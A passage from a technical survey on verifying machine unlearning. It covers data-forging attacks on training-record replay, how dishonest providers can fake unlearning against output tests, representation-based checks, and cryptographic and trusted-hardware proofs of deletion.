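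Neither figure means much unless we know how large honest replay errors are. Thudi and colleagues had left that question open. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these errors in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four networks, ranging from 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters, on tables, images and text. They replayed every step ten times and recorded the largest error.

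At ordinary 32-bit precision, no honest error on the same machine was larger than about 10⁻⁶. Hardware and precision affected the errors more than batch size and the number of parameters, which made little difference. The transformer, with about 660,000 parameters, had larger errors than the image network with 5.7 million. The table gives the results for LeNet, and its first four rows are for 32-bit training with batches of 100.

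| How the verifier replayed LeNet's training | Largest honest error |
|---|---|
| Same type of GPU, ordinary settings | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Different type of GPU, ordinary settings | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Same type of GPU, repeatable routines only | 0 |
| Different type of GPU, repeatable routines only | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit training, float16 format | about 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit training, bfloat16 format | about 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

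Bfloat16 takes up the same space as float16 but keeps fewer significant digits. For the largest image network, the honest error in bfloat16 reached 6 × 10⁻⁴.

The early result's error of 10⁻⁶ is about a hundred times the honest error measured when the verifier has the same type of GPU, so a verifier who knew this would reject the record. When the verifier has a different GPU and both sides use repeatable routines, the honest error is also about 10⁻⁶, so the record looks like an honest one. At a tolerance of 10⁻³, which the survey calls practical, the verifier would accept errors about a thousand times as large as any honest one measured at 32-bit precision.

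Suliman and colleagues also ran the published forging methods on their own records. When every example in a batch had to be excluded, forging produced errors at least 10,000 times as large as the largest honest error in 32-bit and float16 training. In bfloat16, they were still about 100 times as large.

Forging was easier when only one example in a batch had to be removed, since the other examples stay the same and outweigh the change. Even then, forged errors ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error, depending on the example and the stage of training. They came closest to honest errors in bfloat16 training with one forgotten example in a batch of 100, where they were sometimes no larger and sometimes about ten times as large.

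The errors rose and fell with the model's loss on the forgotten example. Once the model has learned an example well, the example's gradient is close to zero, and leaving it out hardly changes the average gradient. Early in training, the gradient is large and there is no good substitute for the example. A forgotten example normally appears once in every pass through the data, so a forged record must replace it in the early steps, where this is hardest, as well as in later ones.

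The verifier therefore has a good chance of detecting a forgery without replaying every step. Suppose a provider trains on 50,000 examples in batches of 100 for 20 passes, which makes 10,000 steps. A single forgotten example appears in 20 of them. If every forged step exceeds the tolerance, a verifier who replays a random 5% of the steps has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and replaying about 14% raises the chance to 95%. One person's request is again the hardest to check, because if the provider has to remove 1,000 examples, about 87% of the batches contain at least one of them, and replaying three random steps is almost certain to expose the forgery.

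These results weaken only the known forging methods. Suliman and colleagues prove that, for a batch of one, two different examples with ordinary labels never give a fully connected network the same gradient. For larger batches, they prove that other batches with exactly the same gradient can exist, but the ones they found included images with pixel values outside the permitted range. They suspect that finding valid batches is computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it.

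### Whether a verifier should accept any error

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) argued in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that a verifier should accept no error. A computer that runs the same software on the same hardware with the same seeds performs the same additions in the same order, so it should get exactly the same result. Any difference, however small, would then be evidence of cheating.

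If the tolerance is zero, a provider needs substitute examples that give exactly the same update. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* sets out conditions under which no other set of examples can produce the state recorded at a given step. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently on the saved states of a real training run, and they held at every state the researchers sampled. The verifier can then rely on a proof about a particular step instead of judging what counts as a small error.

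Suliman and colleagues accept part of this argument. In their tests, the replay error was exactly zero when they restricted the software to repeatable routines and used the same type of GPU. They object that the original hardware is often unavailable, and different GPUs can use different algorithms for the same operation. Restricting both GPUs to repeatable routines did not help, and on LeNet it raised the error between them from about 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁶. A verifier with a tolerance of zero would therefore reject an honest provider that used a different GPU. They also point out that the proof covers only stand-ins from the existing training data, so it does not rule out examples from elsewhere.

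The same problem can arise with a small tolerance above zero. Suppose a verifier replays their own training runs on an RTX 4090, sees errors of about 10⁻⁸ and uses that as the limit. An honest provider who trained on a Tesla V100, an older type of GPU, would fail the check. If the verifier raises the limit to cover machines they have not tested, a dishonest provider can also pass with larger errors. Which of these two mistakes the verifier risks depends on how well they know the provider's hardware.

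Another way to avoid this choice is to make different machines produce the same results. One method is to calculate at high precision and regularly round to a lower precision to discard the differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* explains why this alone fails. If one GPU gets 0.12499 and another gets 0.12501, rounding to two decimals gives 0.12 and 0.13, which turns a tiny difference into a much larger one. The paper examines whether the provider could prevent this by giving the auditor extra information. For example, a record of which way each borderline value was rounded would let the auditor's machine round it the same way. The auditor could then use a tolerance of zero without the original hardware.

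### What random data can and cannot match

The experiments tested particular forging methods on particular networks. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked a more general question: of all possible examples, how many have nearly the same gradient as the forgotten one? For a model f with weights w and a forgotten example x*, they study the set

S_ε = { x : ‖∇f(w; x) − ∇f(w; x*)‖ ≤ ε }

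where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. Every x in this set can replace x* with a gradient error of at most ε.

For linear regression with d input numbers, they compare the size of this set with a region in which the inputs lie within a distance R of the origin and the label lies between −R and R. The set takes up at most this share of the region:

d/(d − 1) · ε/R²

With 100 inputs, R = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the share is about one in 100 million. If a provider had a million retained examples spread evenly over the region, the expected number of stand-ins would be at most 0.01.

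For a broad class of smooth models, they prove that the probability of drawing a stand-in at random is at most

C′ · ε^((d − r)/2) + C · e^(−t₀^ω)

Here r is the number of directions in which changing the example hardly changes the gradient. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance divides the first term by about 10¹⁵. The second term covers extreme examples outside the region the proof analyses, and for a given region it does not shrink with the tolerance.

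The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth in both the weights and the data, and that its curvature does not change abruptly. The gradient must respond noticeably to changes in the example in at least one direction, because otherwise every nearby example would be a stand-in. The data must have a continuous probability density without sharp jumps, and extreme values must be rare. Text as it stands consists of separate symbols and has no such density, so the theorem does not directly cover language models. Dixit and colleagues calculate r for linear regression, where it is 2, and acknowledge that it may be hard to control in general. The constant C′ also grows quickly with d, so for high-dimensional data the bound is informative only at very small tolerances.

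Large batches also weaken the result. If the provider replaces one example in a batch of 1,000, averaging divides the difference by 1,000, so the stand-in's gradient can differ from the original's by 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁶. In the linear regression example, this raises the limit on the expected number of stand-ins from 0.01 to about ten. The theorem is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which forging worked best for a single example in a large batch.

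The theorem covers randomly drawn examples, and Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover examples a provider engineers. They argue that an engineered example would have to be highly atypical, so an auditor could find it by testing whether the recorded batches look like natural data. That does not follow from the theorem. An example almost identical to the forgotten one has almost the same gradient and looks just as natural, so the test would miss it. Thudi and colleagues had already proved that datasets of sufficiently similar examples can forge each other. To detect this kind of substitution, the verifier has to know which examples the provider had before the deletion request.

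### Conditions for an informative record

The check is strongest when the tolerance is zero and the verifier and provider use the same type of GPU, the same software and only repeatable routines. An honest record then replays exactly, so the verifier can treat any difference as evidence against the provider. The provider has to prepare for this before training, because a record made under ordinary settings may never replay exactly. Most developers leave repeatable routines off because they are usually slower.

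If the hardware differs, the verifier can measure honest errors for that pair of machines, using a network of the same design and precision, and set the tolerance just above the largest error. Evidence from Suliman and colleagues suggests that this would catch the known forging methods in 32-bit training in most cases. It would be unreliable for a single example in bfloat16, and developers of large models commonly train at such low precision. In that case, a successful replay is weak evidence that the provider left the example out, and the verifier should report the result as inconclusive.

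Even with a low tolerance, a provider can choose the batches. Zhang and colleagues show that a retraining run can follow every recorded step exactly and still preserve some of the forget set's influence if the provider selects which retained examples go into each batch. The provider therefore needs to commit to its data before training, for instance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint that would reveal any later change. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for cryptographic proofs of unlearning, notes that a stand-in batch need not be the same size as the original, so the commitment should also fix the batch size. A random number that the provider doesn't control should determine the order of the examples. After a deletion request, a fixed rule would remove the forget set from that order, so the provider could not choose the batches.

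A verifier can detect the simplest forgery from fingerprints of the model's states, without replaying any training. In this forgery, the provider falsifies the record of the original training run to hide that the data was used, but the record still ends in the original weights. If the provider had to register a fingerprint of those weights before the deletion request, the verifier would see that the supposedly retrained model is the old one.

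Even a record that satisfies all these conditions covers only the training it lists. That training has to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce from a seed, because a saved model may already have learned the forget set. A record of only a language model's last training stage therefore doesn't show what text the earlier stages used. The check for forgotten examples also finds only the listed ones. A copy under another name or a lightly edited version can stay in the retain set, and the model can learn much the same thing from it. Whether the provider must also remove a copy that someone else contributed depends on what the request covers, and replaying the record can't settle that.

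Full training records are hard to keep for large models. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so saving its state after each of 100,000 steps would take 1.6 million gigabytes. Saving fewer states reduces the storage, but the verifier must then replay longer stretches of training, and errors build up over these even when the trainer is honest. Suliman and colleagues doubt that anyone could replay every step for a large language model, and the largest network in their tests had 5.7 million parameters.

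## When the provider controls the answers being tested

Few verifiers will see a complete training record, so most have to judge a model by its answers. Accuracy checks, membership inference and planted marks all assume that if the responses look like forgetting, the model has changed. This assumption can be wrong even when the provider is honest, if the unlearning method only suppresses information rather than removing it. It is much less safe when the provider is dishonest, because the provider runs the service that returns the responses.

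A person requesting erasure has to identify the records they want removed, and the usual tests then query the model with those same records. Xu and colleagues point out that the provider therefore knows the test questions in advance, and roughly how a model that had really unlearned the records would answer them.

### Why more output measures don't help

A cautious verifier might combine accuracy, confidence and membership scores, hoping that a provider who can fake one can't fake all of them. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, prove a limit on this strategy. Call the verifier's questions and the responses a transcript. Let P be the distribution of transcripts from an honestly unlearned model and Q the distribution from a dishonest service. Then, for any rule that reaches a verdict from the transcript,

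|Pr[pass | honest] − Pr[pass | dishonest]| ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If the two distributions are identical, the verifier passes the dishonest provider exactly as often as the honest one. Accuracy, confidence and membership scores are all calculations on the same transcript, so combining them can't get round the limit.

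Asking more questions can help only if the responses still differ slightly. If the two services' responses to each question are within ε of each other, the distance after T questions is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.001, that limit is 9.5% after 100 questions and 63% after 1,000. With ε = 0, the limit is zero however many questions are asked.

A provider can fake unlearning most easily when it can recognise the test. If the verifier sends varied questions through ordinary accounts, the provider has to imitate, for all users at all times, a model that has unlearned the data. Even if it succeeds, the data it claimed to remove would still influence the weights, and the information could resurface when someone later changes or leaks the model.

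### How often dishonest models passed

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports experiments on three datasets of small images. A dishonest retraining run passed the planted-mark test with a probability of 99.7% to 99.9%, almost the same as honest retraining. The dishonest run also passed the replay of its training record with zero error.

It is less clear how much of the forget set's influence survived. The table gives the F1 score on the forget set, a measure of correct classification with a maximum of 100. The dishonest run had two versions.

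| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Honest retraining | 96.4 | 83.6 | 94.3 |
| Dishonest retraining, version 1 | 98.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 |
| Dishonest retraining, version 2 | 96.3 | 82.4 | 94.6 |

The provider broke the rules in all six cases, but only one of the dishonest scores is clearly closer to the original model than to the honestly retrained one. In most cases, this measure gives little sign that the model kept the data. The dishonest run took slightly longer than honest retraining. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a provider might cheat to get better performance when deletions fall unevenly on different classes. But in that setting, version 2 gained only 1 to 3 points on test pictures, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points across seeds.

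A method that needed less computation left the forget-set scores close to the original model's. Its records passed the replay test at a loose tolerance, but the planted-mark test would have had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of missing it. A verifier who used both tests would therefore have caught the model that most clearly kept the data.

Zhou and colleagues found that deceptive responses passed three output tests 97.0% of the time when the request was to unlearn a whole class of pictures, and 97.7% of the time when it was to unlearn scattered pictures. The tests used accuracy, a membership score and the change in the model's probabilities, and every average rate was at least 94.2%.

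For scattered pictures, the deceptive submissions passed more often than honestly retrained models on every dataset and with every output test. On CIFAR-100, for example, the accuracy test accepted 98.7% of the deceptive submissions and 90.4% of the retrained models, so a regulator who relied on it would have rejected honest providers more often.

### Comparing the inside of the model before and after

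Zhou and colleagues propose checking the model's intermediate calculations instead of its answers. An image classifier processes a picture in a series of blocks, each of which produces a list of numbers called a representation. Only the last step turns these numbers into probabilities for the labels. The verifier runs the original and submitted models on the same pictures and compares their representations. The verifier doesn't need the parameters, gradients or training log, but the software running the models has to expose the representations.

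For each picture, the check calculates four measures of change.

| Measure | What it compares before and after unlearning |
|---|---|
| Activation route shift | Which units respond to the picture, and which respond most strongly |
| Representation shift | The direction in which the list of numbers points |
| Neighbourhood persistence gap | Which ten reference pictures are most similar to this one |
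| Manifold rank drop | How close the picture is to the nearest reference picture with the same label, as a rank among the reference pictures |

If four of a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the same before and after, the two lists contain 16 different pictures, so the overlap is 4/16 and the neighbourhood gap is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The measures can disagree because a picture can move a long way together with its neighbours, or move only a little and end up among different ones.

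The check examines different parts of the model for different deletion requests. For a whole class, it uses the last representation before the labels, where the model separates the classes most clearly. For scattered pictures, it uses the earlier blocks, because traces of single examples can be spread across them. Using only the last representation for scattered pictures lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 74.2%.

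#### Separating a targeted change from general drift

Any further training changes the representations of all pictures, so a large change in the forgotten ones proves little by itself. The verifier therefore draws an equal number of retained pictures and calculates a gap for each measure:

G = average change in forgotten pictures − average change in retained pictures

If the forgotten pictures change by 0.30 on average and the retained ones by 0.28, the gap is only 0.02 and the whole model has drifted. If the retained ones change by only 0.05, the gap of 0.25 suggests a change aimed at the forget set. Without the retained pictures as a control, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for whole classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for scattered pictures.

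When scattered pictures are forgotten, the verifier matches them by class with retained pictures, so the two groups should be equally hard for the model. When a whole class is removed, the retained pictures must come from other classes, and a class that the model represents less stably might move more after any update. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that equal group sizes don't guarantee a balanced comparison in this case.

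#### Setting the threshold by random relabelling

The verifier also needs to know how large a gap can arise by chance. Suppose three forgotten pictures have changes of 5, 6 and 7, and three retained ones have changes of 1, 2 and 3. The gap between the averages is 6 − 2 = 4. There are 20 ways to label three of the six pictures "forgotten", and only the true labelling gives a gap that large. If the labels made no difference, a gap of 4 would occur 5% of the time.

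The check does the same with many more pictures. It shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" 1,000 times and recalculates all four gaps each time, which shows how much each gap varies when the labels mean nothing. For each real gap, it then calculates Z, the number of standard deviations between that gap and the average of the shuffled ones. The final score is the second largest of the four Z values. A model passes if its score is above the 95th percentile of the scores from the shuffled labels.

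This threshold adapts to the model, the data and the request. Using a single threshold for all cases lowered accuracy to 90.6% for whole classes and 84.8% for scattered pictures. Using the same shuffle for all four measures also matters, because the measures tend to rise and fall together.

#### Why two measures must agree

The score is the second largest Z, so a model passes only if at least two measures exceed the threshold. The researchers compared this rule with three alternatives.

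| Score used | Whole class | Scattered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest of the four | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| Average of the four | 97.2% | 93.1% |
| Smallest of the four | 91.9% | 86.4% |
| Second largest | 99.1% | 95.7% |

Using the largest of the four Z values can let a model pass because of one odd measurement, while using the smallest would require every unlearning method to change all four aspects of the representation, which not all methods do. For scattered pictures, retraining gave average Z values between 1.97 and 2.17 on the four measures. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the parameters that matter most to the forget set, gave only 0.96 for activation routes but 1.75 for neighbourhoods and 1.98 for the rank drop.

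The check also puts the burden of proof on the provider, whereas Sommer and colleagues put it on the accuser. The verifier assumes that nothing specific happened to the forget set, and the provider passes only if there is evidence of a targeted change. A weak test therefore fails honest providers instead of passing everyone. At the 5% level, a model that has changed in the same way on forgotten and retained pictures passes by chance at most 5% of the time.

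### What the detection rates measure

The check wrongly rejected 1.1% of the unlearned models for whole-class requests and 5.1% for scattered pictures. It correctly rejected 99.5% and 99.8% of the deceptive submissions, respectively. Each published rate for one method on one dataset comes from 1,000 checks, with ten original models, ten requests per model, and ten repetitions per request using different random draws.

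The rejection rates were easier to achieve because the deceptive submissions left the representations essentially unchanged, and the check's formulas give a model with identical representations a score of zero on all four measures. Three other experiments were harder for the check because the researchers changed the representations without removing the requested data.

| What the researchers did instead of unlearning | Rejected, whole class | Rejected, scattered pictures |
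|---|---|---|
| Continued training on all the data | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| Unlearned other pictures | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Trained further on the forget set | 96.8% | 92.9% |

In the last case, the model became better at recognising the pictures it should have forgotten, yet it passed about 7% of the time for scattered pictures. This rate is above the nominal 5%, presumably because the training causes a targeted change.

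The check is also poor at detecting a provider who removes most, but not all, of the requested pictures. When the researchers removed only a quarter of them before retraining, the model passed 6.8% of the time if the request covered whole classes and 3.7% if it covered scattered pictures. When they removed three quarters, it passed 84.2% and 64.7% of the time.

The acceptance rates have a different weakness, because the check was scored as correct whenever it accepted a model after a recognised unlearning method, whether or not the method had worked well. On CIFAR-10, honestly retrained models labelled 1.5% of the pictures from a removed class correctly, while models treated with SSD labelled 12.8% correctly, and accepting either counted as a success. The 98.9% therefore measures how well the check recognises that an unlearning method was used. A method that changes the representations but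 only suppresses the information could also pass.

The main experiments with scattered pictures also removed many of them, 10% of the training data, or 5,000 pictures on CIFAR-10. When only 1% was removed, or 500 pictures, accuracy fell to 80.6%. If the pictures are independent, the chance variation in the gap shrinks with the square root of their number, so it would be about 16 times as large for one person's 20 photographs as for 5,000 pictures.

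### What the verifier has to trust

Zhou and colleagues assume that the software extracts the representations faithfully from the submitted model. A provider that can tamper with that software controls the evidence, just as it controls the answers in an output test. The verifier must also know that the submitted model is the one that serves users. The paper leaves both problems outside its scope.

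A provider might also try to change the representations so that they look unlearned. Zhou and colleagues argue that this would not be worthwhile, because the direct way to find out what unlearned representations look like is to unlearn, and a provider that has done so might as well submit the result. The verifier also keeps the choice of retained pictures and the threshold secret until after the submission. The argument is plausible, but it covers only the direct way, and they did not test the check against a provider who deliberately altered the representations.

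The comparison also needs the original model. The provider should register a fingerprint of that model before any deletion request arrives. Otherwise it could present a different model as the original, and the verifier would have no reliable starting point. Keeping the original creates a privacy problem, because proving that the new model doesn't contain a person's data requires somebody to store both that data and the old model that still contains it.

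All the experiments used image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the check's accuracy across seven network designs ranged from 96.3% to 99.4% for whole classes and from 91.1% to 96.0% for scattered pictures. One of the seven was a transformer, the design that language models also use. Zhou and colleagues leave generative models to later work.

The case for internal checks is just as strong for language models. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an auditor with internal access can immediately undo methods that change only the prompt or how the model selects its words. For other methods, the paper uses two numbers to describe how reversible the forgetting is. The model's error on the forget set is at least α when the auditor receives it, and some auditing procedure reduces that error to β or less. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, one successful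 procedure is enough to show that most of the forgetting was reversible.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares having internal access with reviewing a program's source code, which gives stronger assurance than probing the program from outside. Its audit separates the information about the erased data that unlearning removed from the information that remains in the model's representations. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) similarly measures how much the intermediate numbers in each layer of a network reveal about the labels.

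### Earlier designs

Xu and colleagues had already tried to make dishonesty harder with a test that needs less access. They use linked pairs of examples, so that the records in the removal request differ from the ones in the test. Before training, the data owner makes small changes to some of their examples, chosen so that a model trained on them misclassifies a separate test picture. The owner later asks the provider to remove the altered examples and queries the model with the test picture. If the model now labels it correctly, the owner concludes that the provider removed the data.

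This method requires only queries, but the owner has to prepare before training and know the network's design. It works against a provider who adjusts answers only for the records in the request, and it stops working if the provider discovers the linked picture. Ordinary further training could also correct the misclassification and cause a false pass. Like planted marks, the method deliberately introduces an error into someone else's model.

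Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, avoid any preparation by trying to reconstruct training pictures from the parameters. Their method relies on a theorem about certain networks trained for a long time. The parameters θ of such a network approach a weighted sum of gradients from its training examples:

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇M(θ; xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training picture, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1), λᵢ is its weight and M is the network's output. A trusted third party searches for pictures that satisfy this equation, before and after unlearning. If a picture resembling the forgotten one appears in the first search but not the second, the third party reports that the provider removed it.

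Changing the answers doesn't affect this test, because it never uses them. But the basic method can recover only examples near the boundary between classes, because only those have a weight above zero. The researchers add a second search stage to recover more. The third party may see reconstructions of other people's data. The researchers tested the method on four sets of small pictures. They also found that some unlearning methods based on further training seemed to strengthen the influence of the pictures they were supposed to remove.

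A third design compares gradients. A different team, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TruVRF*, has the verifier train copies of the original and unlearned models a little further and measure how far the parameters move. They should move less for examples the model has already learned. The team built one test for each of three kinds of dishonest provider:

- A provider may ignore the request. The test compares how strongly the two models react to each class, because the reaction to a class should grow when its examples are gone.
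- A provider may remove only part of the data. The verifier trains stand-in models on different amounts of data, uses them to learn how the reaction depends on the amount, and estimates how much the provider removed. The estimates were off by 4.8% on average for CIFAR-10 and 8.2% for pictures of facial expressions.
- A provider may remove other examples from the same class. The test compares the model's reaction to the requested examples with its reaction to unseen ones, which should be similar after honest removal.

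The first and third tests were right more than 90% of the time on average. The second could help where the representation check is weak, because its average error is much smaller than the shortfall when only three quarters of the data is removed. But the design assumes that the provider hands over a genuine copy of its model. It also depends partly on the model's outputs, because the gradient contains the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct label. In the 2026 comparison, the gradient method rejected only 15.7% of the deceptive submissions for whole classes and 79.6% of those for scattered pictures.

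| Test | Access the verifier needs | Dishonesty it can detect | How a false pass can still occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output measures | Queries | The provider ignores the request and leaves the answers alone | The provider returns the expected answers |
| Linked pairs | Queries, data altered before training, the network's design | The provider changes its answers only for the requested records | The provider finds the linked picture, or later training corrects the error |
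| Reconstruction | Parameters before and after, a trusted third party | The provider changes its answers but not its model | Reconstruction fails for reasons other than removal |
| Gradient comparison | Copies of both models | The provider ignores the request, does part of it or removes other data | The copy is not genuine, or its outputs mislead the test |
| Representation check | Both models, run in software that exposes the representations | The provider leaves the representations alone or changes the wrong ones | The representations are not genuine, or the provider removes only most of the data |

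The representation check is also faster than the gradient method, taking 4.4 seconds on CIFAR-10 compared with 91 seconds. One membership test took 1.6 seconds, but the verifier first needed almost six hours to train 16 stand-in models.

### Laboratory rates and real providers

All these rates come from laboratory tests in which the researchers played both the provider and the verifier. Nobody knows what share of real providers would cheat, or how, so a regulator can't use the rates to work out the probability that a provider who passed was honest. None of these studies documents a real provider faking unlearning, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because most outsiders can only query a model, and query-only tests accepted about 97% of the deceptive submissions.

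## Cryptographic proofs, protected hardware and audits

Few providers will show outsiders their training data or weights, and a provider that shows only its model's answers can control what the verifier sees. A provider can instead use cryptography to prove that it ran a stated procedure on stated data while keeping the data and the model secret.

### Committing to data and proving a computation

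The provider first commits to its data by running the training records through a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, and publishing the result. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint, so the provider can't swap the records later. An outsider can't feasibly reconstruct a photograph from its fingerprint, but could identify a phone number by hashing every possible number and comparing the results.

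For a list that grows, such as a list of deletions, the provider uses a hash chain. Each fingerprint covers the previous fingerprint and the newest record r:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint, so the provider can only add to the end.

The last component is a SNARK, a short proof that someone did a computation correctly. Software rewrites the computation as a long list of equations with one multiplication each. Checking that e = (a + b) · c takes one such equation, and training a small model takes millions. The provider then proves that it knows values that satisfy all the equations and match the published fingerprints. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about those values.

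### Proving a model's whole history

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, by Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, combines these components into a protocol. Its proofs cover every change to the model since its creation, because a provider that proved only the unlearning step could have trained dishonestly beforehand or could put the record back in the next round of training.

The provider and the users first agree on three functions, which create the initial model, train it and unlearn from it. All random choices come from a seed. The protocol then has four steps:

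1. The provider creates the model, commits to an empty training set and an empty deletion list, and proves that the starting weights came from the agreed function.
2. When users contribute data, the provider trains on them and publishes four new fingerprints, for the model, the training set, the deletion list and the stored information that the functions need. It proves that it used the agreed training function, that the deletion list is unchanged and that no record on the list is in the training set.
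3. When users ask for deletion, the provider moves the fingerprints of their records from the training set to the end of the deletion list, runs the unlearning function and proves that it did both.
4. Each of these users receives the part of the hash chain that follows their record. They recompute the chain to its end and compare the result with the published fingerprint. If the two match, the record is on the deletion list, so it can't be in the training set.

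Steps 2 to 4 repeat for as long as the model changes, and somebody has to check each update. Eisenhofer and colleagues consider it enough for a majority of users to be honest and check the updates, and an auditor can also check for them. They prove that a provider can return a deleted record to the training set and still pass every check only by breaking the hash function or the proof system.

They measured the overhead on very small models. Each model trained for three passes on 100 invented records with ten numbers each, and in the unlearning experiments the provider removed ten of the records.

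| What the provider proves | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training, linear regression | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Unlearning by retraining, linear regression | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Unlearning by subtracting stored updates, linear regression | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent, linear regression | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training, network with 2 hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
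| Training, network with 4 hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The largest of these networks has about 50 parameters, and an ordinary laptop could train it in well under a second. With another version of the proof system, a proof can be checked in less than a second, but proving the training of the linear model takes about 34 minutes, and each user needs about eight minutes of one-time preparation. Eisenhofer and colleagues present the experiments as evidence that the approach is feasible and expect faster proof systems to reduce the computing time.

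### A fixed dataset with switches

In *zkUnlearner*, the provider commits to the full dataset once and never changes it. It also commits to a list of bits, one for each example, and sets an example's bit to 0 to remove it. If gᵢ is the gradient from example i and bᵢ is its bit, each training step uses the average

Σ bᵢgᵢ / Σ bᵢ

At each new request, software combines the old and new bits with a logical AND, so a bit that has become 0 can never return to 1. Because each input number has its own bit, a person can also remove part of an example, such as the pixels that show their face.

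This design hides which examples people have removed and how many, whereas Eisenhofer's deletion list reveals the number. It also avoids the long chains in step 4, where someone whose record is followed by a million deletions needs a million fingerprints, or about 32 megabytes at 32 bytes each. The fixed dataset prevents the provider from quietly adding data during retraining.

The framework's main aim is to resist forging, in which retained examples stand in for forgotten ones in the training record. It defines this as a game. The provider wins if it finds a batch d̃ of retained examples that gives nearly the same gradient as some batch d with a forgotten example in it:

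‖∇L(w, d) − ∇L(w, d̃)‖ < ε

Here ε is the allowed error in the gradient. A proof of training doesn't rule this out, so the framework selects batches with a verifiable random function, which produces random numbers along with a proof that the provider didn't choose them. With 1,024 examples and batches of ten, a provider that chooses freely has about 3 × 10²³ possible batches to search, compared with 103 in each pass through the data when the batches are imposed. The provider must also fix the function's key and inputs in advance, or it could try many and keep whichever gave the most convenient batches.

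This makes forging much harder, but the paper leaves open whether the remaining probability is negligible. Its criticism of the older protocol is partly wrong. It describes that protocol as limited to training that uses the whole dataset at every step, but Eisenhofer and colleagues trained on one record at a time. The protocol's real weakness is that it lets the provider choose the seed.

Random batches don't help if the retained data contain a near-copy of the forgotten example, because the model will train on the copy anyway. *zkUnlearner* therefore requires the provider to prove, for each example in a batch, whether its gradient lies within a set distance of the forgotten example's gradient, and flags those within that distance as suspicious. This test could flag many unrelated examples late in training, when most gradients are close to zero. The paper also doesn't settle what to do with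 flagged examples, since removing them might override the rights of the people who contributed them.

Proving one training step on 50 examples took 0.37 seconds for linear regression and 0.94 seconds for a network with four hidden neurons. The detection test took another 0.62 seconds. Checking a proof took 0.2 seconds, and each proof was only 192 bytes. At 0.94 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 2.6 hours, even for this tiny network. This proof system also needs a trusted setup, a preparatory calculation with secret numbers that somebody must then destroy, because anyone who kept them could produce false proofs. The system that Eisenhofer and colleagues used needs no such setup.

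### Proving an edit instead of a training run

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) made proofs practical for a larger model by not proving any training. In its setting, a company distributes a model to phones, and each phone adapts its copy to its owner. If the company later needs to remove something, the phone has to prove, without revealing its adapted model, that it complied. The company publishes a list of weights to set to zero. The phone does this, adjusts the remaining weights with a fixed formula to recover accuracy on the owner's data, and proves that it did both.

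For a transformer-based image classifier, the proof took about two hours and used less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory and about 400 megabytes of storage. Maheri and colleagues put this at more than ten million times faster than verification by retraining, which would therefore take more than 2,000 years. The method works less well on language. On a small language model trained on code, the adjustment recovered only about 70% of the original accuracy.

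The proof verifies that the edit was made, but not its effect. Maheri and colleagues define successful unlearning as closeness to a retrained model, but they measure this only in their experiments. A phone could pass the check even if the company had chosen the wrong weights to set to zero.

### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that runs a program in encrypted memory, where the computer's owner can't read or change it. The chip produces an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software it loaded. A verifier can check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the agreed unlearning program. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that an attestation could replace the SNARK in their protocol.

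The program then runs at close to normal speed, but the verifier has to trust the chip maker. The signature depends on a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists trust in the vendor's hierarchy of keys as one requirement of the technique. Anyone who obtained a signing key could vouch for a program that never ran. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, point out that an attestation shows that the intended program was loaded, but not that it ran to the end without interference. Protected hardware can also leak information through side channels, such as how long an operation takes.

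Scale has been the other obstacle. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described protection on graphics processors as limited to one processor at a time, and so better suited to small checks than to the largest training runs. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described systems that also encrypt the links between several processors and attest the whole arrangement. This doesn't yet show that a provider could attest the largest training runs, which use thousands of processors.

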